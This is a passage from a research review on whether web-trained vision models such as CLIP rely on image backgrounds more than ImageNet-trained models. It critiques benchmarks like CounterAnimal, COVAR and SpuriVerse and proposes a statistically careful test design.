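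The captions for ColoredCOCO name an object and sometimes a colour but never describe the object, and the codes in Wang and colleagues' digit simulations don't distinguish one handwritten 3 from another. Under Xue and colleagues' theory, training on such captions would give little robustness. The two groups' results are therefore compatible if the benefit of contrastive training comes from details that Wang and colleagues left out.

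Evidence from real photos is weaker. Xue and colleagues trained models on COCO's captions and on Conceptual Captions, a set of captioned web images, and tested them on six variants of ImageNet. The contrastive models had higher effective robustness than the supervised ones, but their standard accuracy was lower, so accuracy on the shifted images was about the same. Replacing the captions with labels reduced robustness, as did removing comparisons between images and captions of the same class from the loss. To save computation, the researchers trained only a small network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders in most of these tests. The ImageNet variants also change much more than the background, so the results don't show that better captions reduce background reliance.

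### From theory to web data

Web captions probably lie between the two groups' assumptions. Some describe an animal closely, but many only name it, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that captions often omit details. This could help explain why Fang and colleagues found no benefit from Flickr text, which may contain little information about how an object looks. Xue and colleagues dispute that diverse images alone explain CLIP's robustness, but their own theory predicts that text helps only when it is detailed enough.

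The theory may also overstate how often training compares similar photos. The linear loss contrasts each image with every other caption in the dataset, whereas CLIP's loss contrasts it only with the other captions in its batch. OpenAI limited each search query to 20,000 of the dataset's 400 million pairs. If that many were photos of polar bears, each one would share its batch of 32,768 with only one or two others on average. Over many batches, training would still compare polar bear photos with each other, but it would compare them far more often with unrelated images, where snow is a useful clue.

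CounterAnimal can't settle the dispute, because both theories compare two ways of training on the same images, while the CLIP and ImageNet models it tests were trained on different images. The linear models also don't account for the size of the encoder, although larger CLIP models had smaller drops in accuracy.

More recent evidence gives some support to training on captions. *From What to How* reports that CLIP models were more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but did much worse with ambiguous words and with writing in the image. For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, but a model trained on numbered classes avoids this ambiguity because each meaning has its own class. The comparison on spurious correlations may favour CLIP, because the misleading images included 50 known artefacts specific to the dataset. If the linear classifiers learned from ImageNet's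 labels, they would have been more exposed to those artefacts than CLIP was.

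## How should background tests for web-trained models be built?

A good test would show the same object on several backgrounds, avoid relying on one model to choose those backgrounds, and compare models that recognise the objects equally well. Several tests published since CounterAnimal meet one of these requirements, but usually in a way that violates another.

### The same object on twenty backgrounds

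CounterAnimal compares different individual animals on different backgrounds, so the animals' size and pose can change too. To avoid this, Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset called COVAR ("controlled variants"). They took 50 photos from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including airships and locomotives as well as animals. They then used an image-editing model, Emu2, to produce a version of each photo on each of 20 kinds of background, from beaches to kitchens. They fixed the list of backgrounds in advance, so they did not select backgrounds based on any classifier's accuracy.

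This gave 33,000 images. Adding 11 versions of each, which changed the object's size, viewpoint, orientation, position or framing, brought the total to 396,000.

A CLIP ViT-B/16 choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photos. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

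The 24 points include any damage from the editing. Xiao and colleagues had the same problem with ImageNet-9, where pasting an object onto a fitting background already accounted for 14 of the 20 points. COVAR's main comparison doesn't control for this damage, since it compares edited images with unedited ones. Emu2 also generates a new picture, so it may alter the object as well as its surroundings. The paper's main text reports no check of whether people could still recognise the objects.

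The scores of the strongest models suggest that some of them couldn't. A ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B recognises 65.2% of COVAR's objects on the new backgrounds, while the same kind of model recognised 83.67% of the animals in CounterAnimal's counter group. The two tests use different classes, so the comparison is only a hint.

COVAR probably contains part of the missing control, because some of the 20 backgrounds must suit some of the classes. Comparing edited images of swans on water with edited images of swans in kitchens would cancel out much of the effect of editing damage and need no new images. Showing a sample of the images to people would take a little more work.

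The large number of images also makes the results look more precise than they are. The 33,000 images come from 1,650 originals, and twenty versions of one blurred swan provide less information about swans than photos of twenty different swans would.

### Which mistakes come from the background?

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to sort a model's mistakes by cause. Using the region-blocking method described earlier, they measured how much the similarity to the predicted label fell when each region was blocked. If the regions that mattered were mostly outside the object, they counted the mistake as background-driven. If those regions were on the object, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which accepts images, whether the predicted and true classes look alike.

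On CounterAnimal, their CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the common photos and 46.6% of the counter photos. The background caused 6.23% of the mistakes on common photos and 7.26% of those on counter photos. These background-driven mistakes affected 2.0% of all common photos and 3.4% of all counter photos, so they account for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Around 60% of all mistakes were confusions between similar classes.

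That tenth is probably too low. In the invented example of a polar bear on grass that a CLIP model labels "brown bear", most of the evidence for that label lies on the bear. The method would therefore probably record a confusion between similar animals, even though the model would have been right without the grass. Detecting the grass's effect requires replacing it. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the background, a little under half of the drop disappeared for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, although that is a different model.

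The same method finds more background-driven mistakes on COVAR. The table gives results for 11 of the 18 models on images where only the background was changed. The last column is each model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that were background-driven.

| Model | Training data | Correct | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
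| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% |
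| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 384 pixels | WebLI | 64.1% | 19.8% | 7.1% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO/14 | WebLI | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |

Model size makes little difference here. With LAION-2B data, going from ViT-L/14 to the much larger ViT-bigG/14 leaves the last column at 6.8% and raises accuracy by only 1.9 points. The same step raised accuracy by 10.7 points on CounterAnimal's counter photos. Larger models may be better at recognising animals in awkward natural photos without being much better at ignoring a strange background, but the pattern would be the same if damaged images limited the accuracy models could reach.

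Agarwal and colleagues conclude that carefully filtered data reduces background reliance, but their evidence is thin. Among the ViT-L/14 models, the background-driven share of errors is only slightly lower with DataComp-1B (15.7%) than with LAION-2B (16.9%), and the ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp-1B has a far higher share than OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They also find that smaller patches help. This is clear for the DataComp-1B models, but of OpenAI's two ViT-B models, the one with smaller patches does slightly worse.

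Shrinking the object has a much larger effect. Accuracy for the DataComp-1B ViT-L/14 falls from 62.2% to 32.6%, and the background-driven share of its errors rises from 15.7% to 30.2%. A change of viewpoint lowers accuracy about as much, to 30.3%, but barely affects that share. These results fit Fatima and colleagues' finding that the background matters more for small objects, so a background test should keep object size constant or report results separately for each size.

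All 18 models tested on COVAR are CLIP or SigLIP models. COVAR's objects belong to ImageNet classes, so ImageNet-trained models could be tested on it too, but without their scores, COVAR can't show how the two kinds of model compare.

### Collecting a model's mistakes

A different approach is to start from a strong model's mistakes and work out which ones have a spurious cause, so nobody has to guess in advance which backgrounds are misleading. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* for large vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images.

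One benchmark started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests. GPT-4o got 11,225 of them wrong. It then reviewed its own mistakes and attributed 1,717 to a spurious correlation, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For example, an open umbrella can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy, even though the sun is visible.

To check each suspected feature, the researchers generated ten images with it and ten without. They kept a question if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) was at least 30 points more accurate without the feature. The finished test, SpuriVerse, has 124 original questions, each with ten generated images that contain the misleading feature.

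Background context is only one of four categories that together make up about 30% of its questions. About 37% involve a distracting object that dominates the image, and 33% involve objects that usually appear together.

The selector effect is again strong here. GPT-4o got all the original questions wrong when they were collected, so it would score zero on them if it always gave the same answers. In the later evaluation it scored 15.32%, the joint lowest of 15 models and well below the 40.70% expected from guessing. On the generated images, which show the same features but weren't selected from its mistakes, it scored 47.02%, the third highest. Its joint-last place on the original questions therefore reflects how the researchers found them more than how well GPT-4o handles these features.

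The other 14 models also scored below chance on the original questions, and the best scored 37.90%. They evidently make many of the same mistakes as GPT-4o. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions, but this gap exaggerates how much a typical misleading feature harms them, because the questions GPT-4o got wrong are hard for many reasons.

The check with generated images also has a selection problem. With ten images in each set and a true accuracy of 60% on both sets, a model would show a gap of 30 points or more in the required direction about 13% of the time by chance. If the three models made independent mistakes, a third of harmless features would pass. But 124 of the 194 candidates (64%) passed, so most of the features probably mislead at least one model. Generating ten fresh images for each question after the selection would have removed the chance gaps with very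 little extra work.

Asking the models to look out for spurious features raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.13% to 41.94%. Part of that gain probably also comes from selection, since the questions were chosen because the model got them wrong, and almost any change to the wording will correct some of those answers. Its score on the generated images rose too, from 42.90% to 58.06%, which is better evidence that the warning helps.

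Fine-tuning helped more. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for some of the spurious features and tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy rose from 35.20% to 78.40%, but it did 14 points worse on ordinary questions, apparently because it had been relying on similar spurious features to get some of them right.

### CounterAnimal as training data

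Two studies from May 2026 reuse CounterAnimal's photos to train new classifiers, so they don't measure what CLIP learned from the web.

*SwordBench* tests methods for removing a concept, such as a watery background, from a model's image embeddings. The methods look for a direction in the embedding space that stands for the concept. If h is an image's embedding and v is that direction, scaled to length one, then

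h̄ = h − (vᵀh)v

is the same embedding without its component along v. The study applies this to embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, a model that learns from images without captions or labels.

For CounterAnimal, the researchers trained an animal classifier on photos from the common group and tested it on the counter group. They also merged similar backgrounds, so grass, shrubs and trees became "green", and earth, rock and sand became "ground". This left 37 animals and 10,774 photos. The 37 don't include the African hunting dog, whose two backgrounds, grass and trees, would both have been "green".

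Merging the labels gives each concept more photos, which such methods need. But a method's score on the counter group may not show whether it removed the background, because the counter photos stay harder for other reasons and a direction meant to represent water may also represent the look of animals that live in it.

The two-class tasks in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* are an extreme case. If every ptarmigan in the training photos is on snow and every prairie chicken is on grass, the photos don't show whether the labels refer to the birds or the backgrounds. The test therefore measures whether the bird or the background is easier to read from the embedding. A model could fail it and still classify ptarmigans on grass correctly in ordinary zero-shot use, which doesn't involve the biased training photos.

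The study mainly aims to reduce background reliance. It pastes each cut-out object onto several random backgrounds and averages the embeddings, so that the influence of any one background mostly cancels out. It then trains the image encoder to produce this average whatever the background. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for the hardest combination of animal and background.

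On Waterbirds, with training photos in which background and label always agreed, the method raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 24.5% to 91.8%. Ordinary training on the same pasted images reached 71.4%, so some of the gain comes from the averaging rather than the extra data. On the CounterAnimal pairs, the method improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points. However, the encoder loses much of its ability to recognise scenes, and training it further on biased photos undoes most of the benefit.

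### Newer models

As of October 2026, there seem to be no published CounterAnimal scores in the original 1,000-label setup for SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 (Meta's more recent CLIP model), DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) or current multimodal assistants. Janouskova and colleagues' SigLIP 2 results appear to use only 45 labels. DINOv3 would also need a classifier trained on top of it, or a separate text encoder, before it could name animals.

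On COVAR, SigLIP 2's 384-pixel ViT-B/16 and its ViT-SO/14 are more accurate on new backgrounds than most of the CLIP models, but the background drives a larger share of their errors. The ViT-B/16 makes background-driven errors on about the same share of all images as OpenAI's does, and the ViT-SO/14 makes them on a larger share.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* compares web-trained models with ImageNet models indirectly. It measures how closely the embedding of an object pasted onto a background matches the sum of the separate embeddings of the object and background. With a ViT-B/16 backbone, the average cosine similarity is 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.72 for a model trained on ImageNet. The researchers suggest that SigLIP 2 and CLIP may make background errors because they encode backgrounds strongly.

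That is possible, but a model can represent the background clearly without the background influencing its answer. The scores may also differ simply because CLIP-like models tend to place all natural images in a narrow part of the embedding space, which raises this score for any set of images.

Assistants need a somewhat different test, because they can say that an object is absent. One method in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes an object from a photo and asks the model whether the object is there. A "yes" then comes from the scenery or from traces left by the editing. Another method sorts photos into four groups by whether they contain the object and whether they contain a typical background. The group with the background but no object shows when the background is enough to produce a wrong answer.

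The study covers recent open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and reports that training them to forget such associations usually reduces mistakes without lowering overall performance. It doesn't use CounterAnimal.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested whether assistants can count the parts of familiar things in pictures where the number has been changed, such as a puma with five legs. Removing the background from these pictures raised accuracy by 21.09 points. This comparison is cleaner than CounterAnimal's because the object is the same with and without the background, but counting legs is a different task from naming the animal. The background may bias the model toward the usual number of legs, or simply make the legs harder to pick out.

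### A worked design: the photos

Researchers may want to know whether CLIP models rely on the background more than ImageNet models that recognise the same objects equally well. They could use 45 classes, as in CounterAnimal, but replace some of the animals with objects such as mugs and chairs, which look the same wherever they are.

Each class would need photos on perhaps five backgrounds, with 292 photos on each, half for choosing the backgrounds and half for scoring the models. That makes 65,700 photos, five times as many as in CounterAnimal. If checking a photo and labelling its background takes ten seconds, the whole set would take about 180 hours, or twice that if a second person checks for errors.

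Finding the photos may be harder than labelling them. There might not be 292 usable photos of polar bears on grass, in which case the researchers would have to drop the class or accept a less precise result. They should also keep only one photo of each animal or object, so that twenty photos of the same fox don't count as twenty foxes.

The photos should be newer than every model's training data, which rules out exact copies. This works even for OpenAI's models, whose training data is unreleased. But the test is less reliable for models trained later, which may have seen the photos. For models with public training data, researchers could also find the most similar training image for each test photo and check whether accuracy depends on the similarity. Searching billions of images takes a lot of computing and storage, though far less than training a model on them.

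### Choosing the backgrounds

The next step is to run several selector models, for example two CLIP models trained on different data and two ImageNet models with different architectures. For each class, the test uses the first half of the photos to find the background on which each selector is most accurate and the one on which it is least accurate. It then scores every other model on the second half, using all four selectors' backgrounds. The final comparison should exclude the selectors and the models most closely related to them.

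Testing on new photos removes the part of the drop that comes from chance. In the earlier invented example, all five backgrounds were equally easy for the selector, yet it showed an average drop of 9.4 points. Its expected drop on new photos of the two backgrounds it picked is zero. New photos also remove the part of a related model's drop that came from sharing the selector's mistakes.

Splitting the photos doesn't remove a selector's real weaknesses, so a test should use selectors of both kinds. Existing results show how much using both could matter. The LAION-2B ViT-B/16 drops 10.0 points more than the ImageNet version on CounterAnimal alone, but only 4.1 points more when averaged over CounterAnimal and CounterAnimal-I. The average extra drop is 2.6 points for OpenAI's model and 0.3 for the DFN-2B model.

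Even such an average isn't neutral, since a weak CLIP selector will find photos that are especially hard for weak CLIP models. The researchers should publish the result for each selector next to the average. Running four selectors on 33,000 photos takes little compute, but this step uses up half of the photos. The researchers can make up for some of that loss by swapping the halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the two results. If the two halves give different worst backgrounds for a class, the choice was mostly due to chance.

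### Separating the object from the background

Researchers can photograph the same mug or chair in both places, from the same distance and angle. This is slow, but the photos need no editing and little changes besides the background.

Animals can't be posed on demand, so they need a different control. Researchers can paint the surroundings grey in both groups of photos, as Rubinstein and colleagues did, but leave each animal at its original size and position. This takes little computing, but someone should check a few hundred outlines from each group, especially those of camouflaged animals.

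The relevant measure is the accuracy drop from common to counter photos, minus the same drop when the backgrounds are replaced with grey. The counter photos can be harder for other reasons, as long as the animals stay equally visible after the editing. Grey surroundings are unusual for any model, but both groups have them.

Edited backgrounds would make a useful second control for part of the set. Each animal should appear on a new background of its usual kind and on an unusual one, so that both images contain editing artifacts. People should also try to name the animals in a sample of the edited images. This method takes more work than painting the background grey, and the results depend on the editing model.

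### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Some of a model's ordinary accuracy can come from the background, so it is better to match models by their accuracy on the grey versions of the common photos. Researchers would need to test dozens of models of each kind and fit a trend for each kind, or find pairs with nearly equal accuracy.

Testing finished models takes little compute, but there may be no ImageNet model to match the best CLIP models. Researchers should give the CLIP models everyday class names and average over several prompt templates. They should also use the first half of the photos to find any class that a CLIP model can't identify on any background, and exclude that class for every model.

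The following invented results show how to read such a test.

| Model | Photos | Usual background | Unusual background | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Whole | 84% | 70% | 14 |
| CLIP | Object only | 82% | 74% | 8 |
| ImageNet | Whole | 84% | 73% | 11 |
| ImageNet | Object only | 82% | 74% | 8 |

The two models recognise the objects equally well without a background. The background can't explain 8 points of each model's drop, so the photos in the second group are harder for some other reason. The background accounts for the rest of the drop, which is 6 points for the CLIP model and 3 for the ImageNet model. The usual background raises both models' scores by 2 points, but the unusual background lowers the CLIP model's score by 4 points and the ImageNet model's by 1.

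### How precise would it be?

With 146 scoring photos in each group and 60% accuracy in both, the 95% interval for one class's drop extends

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 146) ≈ 0.112

or about 11 points either way. A drop of 10 points for a single animal is therefore compatible with no effect at all. Averaging over 45 classes divides the uncertainty by √45, which leaves 1.7 points.

The table shows how the interval widens or narrows for other comparisons, assuming the same 60% accuracy. Where the same photos or objects appear twice, the intervals also assume a correlation of 0.5 between the results, meaning that a photo or object classified correctly once is more likely to be classified correctly again.

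| Measurement | One class (points either way) | Average of 45 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop, 146 photos per group | 11.2 | 1.7 |
| Drop, 73 photos per group | 15.9 | 2.4 |
| Drop, the same 146 objects on both backgrounds | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Drop on whole photos minus drop on grey photos | 11.2 | 1.7 |
| The same quantity, CLIP minus ImageNet | 15.9 | 2.4 |

The second row shows what happens if the researchers split a set the size of CounterAnimal instead of collecting more photos. The third shows that photographing the same objects twice helps about as much as doubling the number of photos.

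The answer is in the last row. In the invented results, the background lowers the CLIP model's score by 3 points more than the ImageNet model's, with an interval from roughly 0.6 to 5.4. That interval is just narrow enough to show that the CLIP model relies on the background more, but too wide to show whether the difference is trivial or large. Halving its width would take four times as many scoring photos, bringing the whole collection to about 164,000.

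These intervals apply to the 45 chosen classes. A claim about objects in general is less certain, because another 45 classes would give a different average. If the drops varied between classes with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average drop would be uncertain by 4.4 points either way, and only more classes, not more photos per class, would reduce that. Researchers can estimate both kinds of uncertainty in minutes on an ordinary computer by repeatedly drawing random samples from their results, first of photos within each class and then of the classes.

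Part of the design needs no new photos, because Rubinstein and colleagues have already made CounterAnimal images with grey backgrounds. Running ImageNet models on these images would show whether the background explains any of the difference between CLIP and ImageNet models on that test.
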